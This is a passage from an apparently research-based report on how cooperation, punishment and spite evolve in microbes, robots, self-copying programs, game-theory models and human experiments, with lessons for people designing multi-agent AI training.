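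However, Morgan, Quigley and colleagues (2012) found in *Selection on non-social traits limits the invasion of social cheats* that cheats may fail to invade a patch of cooperating *Pseudomonas* when the bacteria are also adapting to a new environment or, to a lesser extent, to a parasite. Useful mutations mostly arise in the more numerous type, which in such a patch is the cooperators. New pressures like these are common in nature, which may help explain why cooperation is normal among wild microbes.

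Relatedness probably explains why cooperation lasted better in the yeast than in the amoebae. Ratcliff and colleagues transferred three populations of snowflake yeast 35 times without the settling step that had selected for clusters, and did not detect any single-celled strains invading. Each cluster still grew from one cell, so its cells remained closely related. The *Dictyostelium* experiment removed that high relatedness, and cooperation decayed in most of the lines.

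Cooperation can appear in ten populations out of ten and still be fragile. The replicates only show what happens while the experimenter holds the decisive variable constant. Similarly, a developer who trained agents with a hundred seeds and got cooperation every time would still have to find out which features of the environment it depended on.

### Simulated robots and Hamilton's rule

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) used simulated organisms in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, so they could set the decisive variables exactly. Groups of eight small wheeled robots pushed food items to a white wall. Each robot had six sensors feeding a tiny neural network, and its 33 genes set the strengths of the network's 33 connections. For every item it delivered, a robot either kept a reward c or gave it up so that the other seven could share a reward b.

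The team controlled relatedness (r) by choosing how many robots in a group were clones. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit (c/b) and ran 20 populations of each combination, 500 in all, for 500 generations. Altruism spread in every treatment where r exceeded c/b, as Hamilton's rule predicts, and fell close to zero where r was below c/b.

In the treatments where r exactly equalled c/b, selection favoured neither sharing nor selfishness, so chance determined how each population evolved. Average altruism stayed near its starting value of one half, but the variation between populations was more than ten times as large as in the other treatments. If reruns of the same environment produce very different results, a designer might therefore suspect that its incentives are close to balanced.

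The results matched theory even though most mutations interacted with other genes and many had large effects, both of which violate the rule's usual assumptions. But the experimenters made cooperation easy to find. One output of the network was used only to choose between sharing and keeping, and the value of sharing did not depend on what the others did. In nature it often does, which is one reason biologists can seldom measure b and c. A developer may also struggle to measure them in a complex simulated world.

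*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports a similar split. In ten runs of 500 generations with clones as partners, robots evolved to help each other often. In ten runs with unrelated partners, they helped less than they would have by accident, so they were actively avoiding helping. The robots had no memory, so they could not return favours.

Relatedness matters less when there is no selfish option. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes another experiment by Waibel, Floreano and Keller, in which some food tokens were too heavy for one robot. When the arena held only heavy tokens, the robots evolved to cooperate in pushing them. When it also held light ones, unrelated robots went for those, and only related robots still worked together on the heavy ones. Agents trained only on tasks that need two of them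 might look just as cooperative as the robots that had only heavy tokens, but stop cooperating when they meet a task they can do alone.

### Programs that had to evolve copying as well

In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) filled a simulated pool with 16,384 programs, each made of 32 random bytes of machine code for the Z80, a processor from the 1970s. In every round, the simulator gives each program 24 units of energy and pairs it with another. It joins the two programs into one loop of memory, and both run at once, able to read and rewrite the whole loop. Each instruction uses one unit of energy, and the program with more energy runs faster.

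There is no instruction for reproducing, so a program spreads only if it contains code that copies the program over its partner. That code can be as short as 11 bytes. There is an instruction for stealing energy, but the program that steals gains only 80% of what its partner loses, and the rest disappears. Suppose that copying uses 11 units of energy and a theft takes 16. A program's energy then changes as follows.

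| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Program does not steal** | +13 | −3 |
| **Program steals** | +25.8 | +9.8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. With random partners and no memory, standard theory predicts that thieves will take over. In the experiment, self-copying programs emerged from the random bytes and stealing stayed low. Jha and colleagues ran ten seeds for each of 24 combinations of theft size and efficiency. Thieves averaged about a fifth of the population at every efficiency level, but their share ranged from 8% to 31% depending on the size of the theft.

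In their explanation, theft wastes energy, so a pair of thieves burns up its shared supply, slows down and may fail to finish copying. Programs that don't steal build up reserves over many rounds, and can then run fast enough to overwrite a thief before the thief finishes copying. But waste can't be the whole explanation, because making theft more efficient did not produce more thieves.

In a simpler model, the outcome depended on the timing of reproduction. Defectors took over when agents were selected for copying by the energy they held after an encounter, because they could immediately turn what they had taken into offspring. With the same payoffs, cooperators took over when selection was based on the energy agents held before the encounter. When the timing could also evolve, cooperation won as long as mutual defection did not add energy to the system, and kept a substantial share even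 when it did.

When some places supplied much more energy than others, populations with random partners got stuck as simple, low-energy programs, while populations whose members met only their neighbours evolved complex cooperative programs. In another version, programs earned energy by doing sums, and came to favour a joint sum over a safer one that each could do alone. Success at the joint sum fell sharply when the programs had to find their own way of passing each other the numbers.

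The most worrying result for a designer comes from an experiment in the appendix, where Jha and colleagues added an instruction for giving energy away and let the program with more energy run first. With the size of transfers fixed, stealing spread through much of the population when the simulator deducted the energy for each operation from the program running it, but sharing dominated when it deducted the energy from the program whose memory was in use. A programmer could easily choose between these rules for reasons unrelated to cooperation.

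"Cooperation" here also means only not stealing energy, and a program that never steals still reproduces by erasing its partner. The main experiments therefore show that restraint towards a shared resource, which is much weaker than concern for others, can evolve in a harsh setting.

### From simple organisms to minds

Waibel and colleagues point out that their robots evolved altruism without sophisticated cognition, and that the same principle of selection applies to artificial organisms with heritable traits. If developers kept and copied whole agents according to their scores, Hamilton's rule should apply to those agents, however clever they were. It is less clear how far the rule applies to agents that learn by reinforcement within their lifetimes, since they can change their behaviour without reproducing.

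Walker and colleagues describe amoeba clones that cheat when mixed with others but build normal fruiting bodies alone, so testing a clone by itself would not reveal the cheating. An earlier screen identified more than 100 genes whose loss was predicted to produce such cheats. AI agents that can tell their partners apart have at least as much scope to vary their behaviour by partner, so good conduct among copies of one agent is weak evidence about how it would treat anyone else.

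The failures are harder to generalize to more capable agents than the successes are. Most of these organisms and programs could not remember a partner, and none could make an agreement, so their cooperation depended almost entirely on relatedness and the layout of the environment. People routinely cooperate with unrelated strangers, so the collapse of cooperation among unrelated amoebae doesn't show that more capable agents would fail in the same way.

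## Mathematical models of cooperation, and how their results depend on assumptions

Evolutionary game theory lets researchers study agents with abilities that amoebae lack, such as remembering a partner or knowing a stranger's reputation. In its models, each agent in a population follows a strategy, such as always cooperating, and earns payoffs by playing a game with others. Strategies that earn more leave more copies, through reproduction or imitation. Occasionally an agent mutates, meaning it switches to a random strategy.

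*Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024) uses a common version of this process with 50 agents. At each step, one random agent reconsiders its strategy. With a small probability, called the mutation rate, it picks another strategy at random. Otherwise it compares its payoff with that of another random agent, and the more the other agent earns, the more likely it is to copy that agent's strategy. A setting called the intensity of selection controls how strongly payoffs affect this choice. If the other agent earns 2 points more, the probability of copying is 88% at an intensity of 1, 55% at 0.1, and 50% at zero, where payoffs have no influence.

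Many of these models use a simple prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator gives up c so that its partner gains b. If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else and a fraction x of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns bx − c on average and a defector earns bx. Defectors always earn c more, so the number of cooperators shrinks until none are left. With b = 5 and c = 1, the average payoff falls from 4, when everyone cooperates, to 0, when no one does. Nowak concludes that natural selection works against cooperation unless a specific mechanism supports it.

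### Nowak's five rules

Nowak's five rules give the ratio of b to c that each of five mechanisms requires.

| Mechanism | Setting | Cooperation can evolve if | When b/c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Partners have relatedness r | b/c > 1/r | r is above 0.2 |
| Direct reciprocity | The same two agents meet again with probability w | b/c > 1/w | w is above 0.2 |
| Indirect reciprocity | An agent knows its partner's reputation with probability q | b/c > 1/q | q is above 0.2 |
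| Network reciprocity | Each agent interacts only with its k neighbours | b/c > k | There are fewer than 5 neighbours |
| Group selection | There are m groups of up to n agents, and groups that grow faster split more often | b/c > 1 + n/m | n is below 4m |

"Can evolve" means different things in different rows. For direct reciprocity, the condition ensures only that an established population of reciprocators can resist a few defectors. A single reciprocator in a large population of defectors needs a higher w, above 3/7 (about 0.43) at the same b/c of 5, to have a better chance of taking over than luck alone would give it. For the kin, network and group rules, one condition covers both resisting defectors and spreading among them.

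The group rule also assumes that no one moves between groups. In Nowak's derivation, migration increases the right-hand side by the average number of newcomers who join a group during its lifetime. If n is three times m and b/c is 5, one newcomer per group lifetime is enough to remove the advantage of cooperating.

### One network and three ways of replacing agents

*A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) derived the network rule for one way of replacing agents, and showed that other ways give different results. Suppose everyone has k = 4 neighbours, and helping a neighbour gives that neighbour b = 5 and takes c = 1 from the helper. A cooperator helps all four neighbours, so it loses 4 in total and receives 5 from each neighbour that cooperates.

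Under death-birth updating, a random agent dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, with chances proportional to their fitness. Suppose a cooperator and a defector are competing, and each has three other neighbours. Offspring settle next to their parents, so agents of the same kind cluster together, and the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does. That extra neighbour is worth 5 and helping costs 4, so the cooperator is ahead by 1. In general it is ahead by b − ck, which is positive when b/c exceeds k.

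Birth-death updating reverses the order by first picking an agent to reproduce, with probability proportional to fitness, and then replacing a random neighbour with its offspring. The competitors are now a cooperator and a defector who live next to each other. The cooperator still has one more cooperator among its other three neighbours than the defector has among its own, but the defector also has the cooperator as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same amount of help, and the cooperator is behind by the 4 it gives up to help others. Raising b doesn't close this gap because it benefits both equally.

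Under imitation updating, a randomly chosen agent either keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, again with chances proportional to fitness, so its own payoff now matters. At the edge of a cluster, defectors earn more than cooperators and so are less likely to switch, which raises the threshold to k + 2.

| Update rule | Selection favours cooperation if | Does it when k = 4 and b/c = 5? |
|---|---|---|
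| Death-birth | b/c > k | Yes, because 5 is above 4 |
| Imitation | b/c > k + 2 | No, because 5 is below 6 |
| Birth-death | Never | No |

In a population without fixed neighbours, these three rules give almost the same results.

A "yes" in this table means only that a single cooperator is more likely to take over the population than it would be if payoffs had no effect. In a population of 100, the chance without any payoff effect is 1%. If payoffs have a weight of 1% in fitness, as in the simulations by Ohtsuki and colleagues, their approximate formula gives a chance of about 1.5%, so the cooperator's line still dies out about 98 times in 100. The rule also assumes a large population and weak selection, and in small simulated populations cooperation needed a somewhat higher ratio than k.

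The finding that selection never favours cooperation under birth-death updating also depends on using that procedure at every step. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, used death-birth updating at some steps and birth-death updating at others. With any share of death-birth steps, however small, selection could favour cooperation if b/c was high enough. They explain that under pure birth-death updating, a cooperator makes its neighbours fitter and therefore more likely to replace it. This exactly cancels the advantage of living among cooperators, but even a small change to the procedure means the two effects no longer cancel. Natural populations don't follow either procedure strictly.

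*Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* also covers two rules in which payoffs affect who dies instead of who reproduces, and shows that selection can favour cooperation only if payoffs matter in the second step, when neighbours compete. A developer who bred agents on a grid would also have to choose which step payoffs affect, and this could easily look like a technical detail. Deleting random agents and filling each gap from the best-scoring neighbours resembles death-birth updating, while copying the best scorers over random neighbours resembles birth-death updating.

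### When having neighbours reduces cooperation

Neighbours can have the opposite effect in other social dilemmas, such as the snowdrift game. In this game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would prefer the other to shovel, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. Game theorists write R for the payoff when both players cooperate and P when both defect. When only one cooperates, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The prisoner's dilemma has T > R > P > S. In the snowdrift game S is larger than P, so the best reply to a defector is to cooperate.

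Some cooperation therefore survives even if everyone meets everyone. With R = 1, P = 0, T = 1.6 and S = 0.4, the population settles at 40% cooperators. Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in 2004 that having players interact only with their neighbours on a grid raised cooperation when T was low, but reduced it when T was medium or high. Hauert's 2004 tutorial, *Cooperation in structured populations*, explains that a player in this game does best by doing the opposite of its neighbours, so compact clusters of cooperators break up into thin filaments. When T is high enough, cooperators on the grid die out. The tutorial describes the result as very robust because it holds whether players update together or one at a time, and on grids of different shapes.

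In *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008), Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez found that Hauert and Doebeli's result doesn't hold for all copying rules. They simulated 1,681 games with different values of T and S, using 10,000 agents and 100 runs per game, and repeated this for several copying rules and networks. In Hauert and Doebeli's model, agents copied better-earning neighbours with a probability that depended on the difference in payoffs. If agents always copy their best-earning neighbour instead, a grid can increase cooperation in the snowdrift game as well. This explains why a 1996 study of an equivalent game had reached the opposite conclusion.

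The copying rule matters just as much in the prisoner's dilemma. Nowak and Robert May showed in 1992 that cooperators could survive on a grid by forming clusters, and many researchers took this to mean that living among neighbours generally helps cooperation. Roca and colleagues found that the benefit practically disappears unless agents always copy the best earner. The benefit was robust only in the stag hunt, where both players do best if both cooperate but a lone cooperator loses out. In that game, a grid increased cooperation under every copying rule they compared, though much less under one of them.

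The type of grid also mattered. On a grid where each agent has four neighbours, none of those neighbours are neighbours of each other, and the grid did about as well as a random network. With eight neighbours, three sevenths of the pairs of neighbours are neighbours of each other, and the effect was much larger. These findings fit the rule b/c > k, because with eight neighbours the rule requires a benefit more than eight times the cost, which few of the simulated dilemmas offer.

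Agents that learn by reinforcement usually don't copy their neighbours. *Promotion of cooperation on networks?* (2009) examines agents that choose the best reply to their neighbours' current moves, which is somewhat closer to reinforcement learning than copying is. Among these agents, a network generally promotes cooperation only in the stag hunt.

### Repeated games

If two agents meet repeatedly, the threshold for sustaining cooperation depends on the payoffs. Against a partner who never forgives a defection, steady cooperation is worth more than steady defection when the probability w of another round exceeds

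(T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the formula gives the threshold of one half from the earlier example. The threshold rises to three quarters if T is 9 and falls to one third if T is 4. In the game with costs and benefits, the formula reduces to c/b, which is Nowak's rule for direct reciprocity. In reinforcement learning, the discount factor, which sets how much weight an agent gives to later rewards, plays the same role as w.

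The threshold also assumes that the players don't know which round is the last. If they know, they have no reason to cooperate in the last round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first round.

A high enough w makes cooperation possible but doesn't make it secure. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if it does better than any newcomer that is still rare. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) explain that no strategy in this game meets that standard, a result they credit to Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein. They add that a population can always leave an equilibrium in two steps. First a harmless newcomer spreads by chance, and then its presence lets another strategy invade.

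Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move, illustrates this. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and w = 0.75, each pair plays four rounds on average, and tit-for-tat players earn 12 from a game with each other. A defector earns 7 against them, so defectors can't invade. But agents who always cooperate also earn 12, so their share of the population can grow by chance, and defectors earn 16 against them. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than five ninths of the population, a defector earns more than anyone else, and defection spreads.

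Cooperation can return in a similar way. In a population of defectors, a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting earns as much as everyone else, so it too can spread by chance. Unlike the defectors, it cooperates after its partner does, so when it makes up more than about 26% of the population, a strategy that cooperates twice and then copies its partner can invade.

García and van Veelen simulated populations of 512 and 1,024 agents with these payoffs and this value of w, which is far above the threshold of one third. They did not limit how complex the strategies could be. The populations kept cycling between cooperation and defection. García and van Veelen conclude that more sophisticated agents would not escape the cycle, and that how new strategies arise has more influence on the level of cooperation.

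The argument shows that cooperation will eventually collapse, but not how soon, and a developer could stop training during a cooperative period. But agents that kept learning after release would face the same drift.

Whether researchers see the collapse depends partly on how long they run a simulation. García and van Veelen review a study by Fogel, which reported that cooperation emerged from a population of defectors, but most of its runs lasted 200 generations and none lasted more than 1,000. Lindgren's simulations ran for up to 90,000 generations and showed cycles.

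### Errors, permitted strategies and mutation

Mistakes can change which strategy does best. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, which provokes more retaliation. A more generous version forgives a defection with probability 1 − c/b, or 80% of the time when b/c is 5. Another strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move after earning T or R and switches after earning P or S. Between two such players, an accidental defection leads to one round of mutual defection, and then both cooperate again. After accidentally defecting against an unconditional cooperator, a win-stay, lose-shift player keeps defecting, so unconditional cooperators can't spread as they do among tit-for-tat players. But defectors can invade win-stay, lose-shift, according to García and van Veelen.

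The results also depend on which strategies the modeller allows. If the only options are tit-for-tat and constant defection, tit-for-tat is safe above the threshold. Adding unconditional cooperation makes the collapse possible, and adding suspicious tit-for-tat makes part of the recovery possible. Tit-for-tat became famous by winning Axelrod's computer tournaments, but Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalysed the data and found that its success depended on the design of the tournament, the measure of success and the payoffs.

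Mutation combined with weak selection can even make an ineffective mechanism look successful. In one of the models by Han and colleagues, agents can defect, cooperate, or cooperate and give up some of their payoff to punish defectors. When selection is very weak, each strategy makes up about a third of the population, so about two thirds of the agents cooperate even if the punishment harms no one.

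### More cooperation can mean lower welfare

Han and colleagues also compared how much agents cooperate with their total payoff, after subtracting what is spent on encouraging cooperation. In their models of individual incentives, some agents gave up 1 unit of payoff after each game to reduce a defector's payoff or, in a separate model, to increase a cooperator's. Punishment usually produced more cooperation than reward, but reward usually produced a higher total payoff. Increasing the amount a defector lost, while the punisher still gave up 1 unit, usually lowered the total payoff.

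They then modelled an outside institution that pays for the incentives. Reward and punishment of equal strength and efficiency produced the same level of cooperation, but welfare (total payoff minus the institution's costs) was positive across a much wider range of settings with reward than with punishment. Welfare was often highest with moderate incentives. It peaked with about 80% of agents cooperating when each unit spent on punishment took three units from a defector, and with about 50% cooperating when each unit spent on reward gave a cooperator only 0.7 units.

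Reward's advantage over punishment comes partly from how the models count payoffs. An agent that gives up 1 so that another gains 3 adds 2 to the total, whereas any punishment subtracts from it. The general warning still seems sound, because a developer who measures only the share of cooperative moves could choose an environment that leaves the agents worse off overall.

### Findings that hold across models

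Some findings depend much less on the details. Suppose that helping costs a cooperator c in every encounter and gives the recipient b, and that cooperators receive help in a fraction p of their encounters and defectors in a fraction d. Cooperators earn more on average only if bp − c > bd, or p − d > c/b. With b/c = 5, p must be more than 20 percentage points higher than d. Interactions among relatives, neighbours or group members can create this difference by bringing cooperators together, which biologists call assortment. Reciprocity and reputation create it by directing help towards those who help.

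Nowak shows that the payoffs for group selection have the same structure as those for kin selection if m/(m + n) replaces relatedness. The payoffs for direct and indirect reciprocity are the same up to a constant factor when w equals q. A later review, Rand and Nowak's *Human cooperation* (2013), repeats that cooperation arises only when interactions have some such structure. Lehmann and Keller's classification, summarised in *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse*, likewise traces altruism to reciprocity or shared genes.

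Assortment is necessary for this kind of altruism but not always sufficient. In the network where each individual has four neighbours, cooperators earn more on average than defectors even under birth-death updating. Selection still doesn't favour them, because their offspring often replace other cooperators.

Some more specific results are also robust. Roca and colleagues found that it seldom matters whether agents update together or one at a time, and that rewiring a few links in a grid makes almost no difference. Righi and Takács (2018), in *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, found that direct reciprocity prevails over indirect reciprocity in networks as long as agents remember their partners well. When direct reciprocity is unavailable or memory is poor, reputation-based strategies can take over and support cooperation. These results held under different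 update rules, selection pressures and starting conditions.

Proving what follows from a model's assumptions doesn't show that a real system satisfies them. Standard theory wrongly predicted that thieves would take over Jha and colleagues' population of self-copying programs. The mathematics was correct, but the theory assumed that agents turn their gains into offspring at once, which was only partly true of those programs.

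Roca and colleagues doubt that general laws will apply across a wide range of practical settings, and recommend modelling the particular game, population structure and process of change in each case. For reinforcement learning agents, the process of change is the learning algorithm, and none of the update rules above describes it exactly. Developers can use the models as a reason to look for assortment or reciprocity and as a guide to which details to vary, but they have to find the thresholds for trained agents by experiment.

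## Punishment, spite and hostility to outsiders as companions of cooperation

Conditions that select for cooperation may also select for unwelcome traits. People cooperate with strangers, but they also give up resources to punish one another, sometimes harm others even when doing so hurts themselves, and often distrust outsiders. A developer who recreates the conditions behind human cooperation could get these habits as well if cooperation depends on them, but might be able to leave them out if they just happened to evolve alongside it.

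### A public goods game with punishment

Most of the evidence on punishment comes from the public goods game, a group social dilemma. In the version used in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), four players each receive 20 tokens and choose how many to put into a group project. Each token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group receives 1.6 in total but the contributor loses 0.6. Players then see the contributions and can spend tokens to punish each other, with each token spent taking three from the target.

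Suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing.

| | Each of the three contributors | Fourth player | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody punishes | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| Each contributor spends 3 tokens on punishing the fourth player | 21 | 17 | 80 |
| The fourth player contributes 20 as well, and nobody punishes | 32 | 32 | 128 |

Punishment makes free riding a bad choice, since the fourth player ends up with 17 tokens instead of the 32 that contributing would have earned. But it also destroys 36 tokens, leaving the group no richer than if nobody had contributed. If the fourth player contributes from then on, the group gains 12 tokens a round and makes up the loss in three rounds.

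Each contributor would also prefer to let the others punish. If only two punish, the free rider gets 26, still less than 32, and the third contributor keeps 24 instead of 21. Theorists call the third contributor a second-order free rider. Explaining why anyone punishes despite this temptation is a central problem in the field.

### Whom people punish

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran this game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and nobody learned who had punished them. The team classed punishment as antisocial if the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher.

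Students punished free riders to a fairly similar degree everywhere, but antisocial punishment, meaning punishment of people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher, varied enormously. It was rarest in Boston and Melbourne and most common in Muscat and Athens. In some cities, it was as harsh as the punishment of free riders. The table gives average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in nine of the cities.

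| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Dnipropetrovsk (now Dnipro) | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Without punishment, students in Muscat contributed slightly more than those in Boston, and students in Melbourne contributed least of all. So the option to punish did much more than magnify existing differences. It raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though the evidence was weak in some of these, and made no significant difference in the other five. Contributions declined almost everywhere without punishment. With it they held steady or rose, but the averages ranged from 29% to 90% of the tokens.

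The more antisocial punishment a city had, the less its students contributed (a rank correlation of −0.90). The causation may run both ways, because cities where students contributed little in the first round, before anyone had punished anyone, went on to have more antisocial punishment. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, a 2024 experiment that manipulated how many players cooperated, found that high cooperation led to more antisocial punishment, the opposite of the pattern across cities.

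Revenge explains some antisocial punishment. Students who were punished in one round handed out more of it in the next, an effect that was clear in seven cities. But Bryson, Mitchell and Powers point out in *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* that antisocial punishment also occurred in the first round, when there was nothing to avenge. Sometimes the lowest contributor punished the second lowest, apparently to keep free riding while getting that player to contribute more.

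Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weak rule of law, and in countries where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that punishment benefits a group only where norms of cooperation are strong. The data come from one group of students per city, so they can't establish whether weak institutions cause antisocial punishment, result from it, or share a cause with it.

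Later studies have found antisocial punishment elsewhere. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) found that it also damaged cooperation in Southern Europe. *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment* found that, in a two-player stealing game, participants in India were about ten times as likely as those in the United States to punish a partner who had not stolen.

### Punishment outside universities

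Students are an unusual sample. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) covers 1,762 adults from 15 populations, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Samburu herders in Kenya and residents of Missouri. In one game, a player offered a partner a share of a day's wage. If the partner rejected the offer, neither got anything, so rejecting a low offer was a costly way to punish the player who made it.

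In every population, people rejected offers more often as the offers approached zero, but rejection rates varied widely. In five of the societies, fewer than 15% of people rejected an offer of one tenth, compared with more than 60% in four others. People in six populations also tended to reject offers that were too generous, which resembles antisocial punishment. In another game, a bystander could spend a fifth of their own money to punish a player who had shared nothing with a partner. About 28% of the Tsimane and Hadza were willing to, compared with more than 90% of the Gusii and Maragoli.

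Populations that punished selfish players more readily also gave more away in a third game, where givers could not be punished. This is some of the best evidence that altruism and punishment are linked, though it rests on a correlation across 14 populations. How much the games reflect daily life is also unclear. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* notes critics' objection that bystanders in small-scale societies rarely accept a loss to punish anyone, and cites field research in which people kept their losses small by punishing together.

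### Punishment can enforce any rule

Punishment can also sustain behaviour that helps nobody. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) describes two models that Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed in 1992. In the first, punishment induces free riders to cooperate. If punishers gain enough from this to make up for what they lose by punishing, they can coexist with both ordinary free riders and second-order free riders, who cooperate but don't punish. In the second, punishers also punish second-order free riders, and almost any behaviour can then become stable.

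A simplified version shows why. Suppose that following a custom costs each person c, and that the group inflicts a total harm of p on anyone who breaks the custom or fails to enforce it. When everyone complies, there is almost nobody to punish, so enforcement costs next to nothing. Each person does better by complying whenever

p > c.

Punishment can stabilise a custom whether or not the custom is beneficial. Espín, Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2022), in *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour*, give food taboos, clothing customs and female genital cutting as examples. They favour the theory that helpful norms win out because groups that have them outcompete groups that don't.

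Krasnow and colleagues question whether real people punish those who fail to punish, and think punishment and cooperation can evolve without competition between groups. In their simulations, agents belonged to several overlapping groups, punished free riders only some of the time, and cooperated when anyone who had punished them before was present. Punishment and cooperation evolved through individual advantage alone, even in sizeable groups, but the agents could not punish cooperators.

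That restriction is common and can decide the result. David Rand and colleagues showed in 2010 that allowing antisocial punishment can prevent punishment and cooperation from evolving together. Rand and Nowak then gave agents in a public goods game the full set of punishment strategies. According to *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff*, punishment then no longer increased cooperation, and selection favoured substantial antisocial punishment under a wide range of conditions.

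Other models give more hopeful results. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, also allowed every strategy and found that coordinated punishment of free riders can emerge, though antisocial and opportunistic behaviour limits how long it lasts. Salahshour (2021), in *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, found that punishment that supports cooperation evolves when individuals contribute to a shared punishment fund. Bryson and colleagues report that antisocial punishment never evolved in their models unless punishers gained some extra benefit, which they suggest is social status. That conflicts with Rand and Nowak's result, so it is not yet clear from theory whether to expect antisocial punishment by default.

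### Learning agents that enforced a pointless rule

*Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021) used multi-agent reinforcement learning to test the enforcement of arbitrary rules. Eight agents gathered berries worth 4 points each. One kind was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent began earning only 1 point per berry. The delay made it very hard for an agent to work out which berry had harmed it.

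Agents could fire a beam that took 20 points from the agent firing it and 35 from the agent it hit. In one condition, the poisonous berry was taboo, and eating it marked an agent by changing its colour as seen by the others. An agent that hit a marked agent gained 15 points instead of losing 20. In another condition, a harmless berry was also taboo.

The agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry without a taboo. When eating it was taboo, they first became skilled at punishing violations and then learned to avoid the berry. Adding a pointless taboo on a second berry led them to avoid both, and they avoided the poison sooner and more thoroughly. The extra violations gave them more practice at enforcement, a skill that applies to any rule. But the pointless taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training, perhaps because enforcing and obeying it also reduced reward.

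The experimenters chose the taboos and rewarded agents for punishing violators, so the study is weak evidence on whether punishment would emerge unprompted. It does show that learning agents will enforce a useless rule as readily as a useful one if the incentives are the same. The agents also quickly stopped firing at unmarked neighbours, which lost them points and earned nothing. A designer who controls the rewards can therefore discourage misdirected punishment, at least in a simple world, although rewarding agents for punishing particular acts comes close to training them directly.

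### Policing in insect colonies

Insects also enforce cooperation. Workers of many ants, bees and wasps can't mate but can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker is related to her own sons by 0.5 and to the queen's sons, her brothers, by 0.25. Her relatedness to another worker's sons depends on how many males fathered the colony. With n equal fathers, it is

1/8 + 1/(4n).

If all the workers have one father, a worker's relatedness to other workers' sons is 0.375, so she does better if those sons replace the queen's. With two fathers it is 0.25, the same as her relatedness to the queen's sons, so she has no preference. With ten it is 0.15, so she gains by destroying other workers' eggs, even though she would still gain by laying her own.

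In 2006, Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks compared nine wasp species and the honeybee. Fewer workers laid eggs in species where nestmates destroyed those eggs more effectively. Workers in these species also tended to be less closely related to each other, so based on kinship alone, more of them should have laid eggs.

Close kinship probably got insect colonies started, as the monogamy hypothesis proposes, but policing seems to account for much of workers' restraint in laying eggs today. Workers that don't lay because nestmates would eat their eggs might start if the policing stopped. Agents trained under constant enforcement could likewise behave cooperatively without having a cooperative disposition.

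### Spite and the scale of competition

A spiteful act harms both the actor and its target. Andy Gardner and Stuart West argued in 2004 that spite evolves more easily when competition is local, because harming one rival then improves the position of the remaining competitors, including the actor.

Suppose n agents have equal scores and compete for the same places in the next generation, in proportion to those scores. One agent pays c to reduce another's score by d. Its share of the total rises only if

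d > (n − 1)c.

If everyone starts with 10 points and an agent gives up 1 to destroy 3 of another agent's, its share of the total rises from 50% to 56% in a group of two. Its share stays at 25% in a group of four and falls from 1% to about 0.9% in a population of 100. The same act can therefore be worthwhile or wasteful depending on the number of competitors.

Behaviour in experiments partly fits this logic. Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013), in *Homo homini lupus?*, interpret antisocial punishment as competition for status and review studies that varied its price. In a Swiss experiment, antisocial punishment disappeared when it cost the punisher as much as the target. In an experiment with Dutch speakers, it made up 28% of all punishment when the punisher spent one unit to destroy three of the target's, but 13% when the punisher spent three units to destroy one. The antisocial punishment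 that remained is hard to explain as an attempt to get ahead of the target, since the punisher lost more than the target did.

A developer can create local competition unintentionally. Keeping the best scorer from each small group rewards an agent for lowering its neighbours' scores, whereas comparing scores across a large population mostly removes that reward.

### Altruism and war

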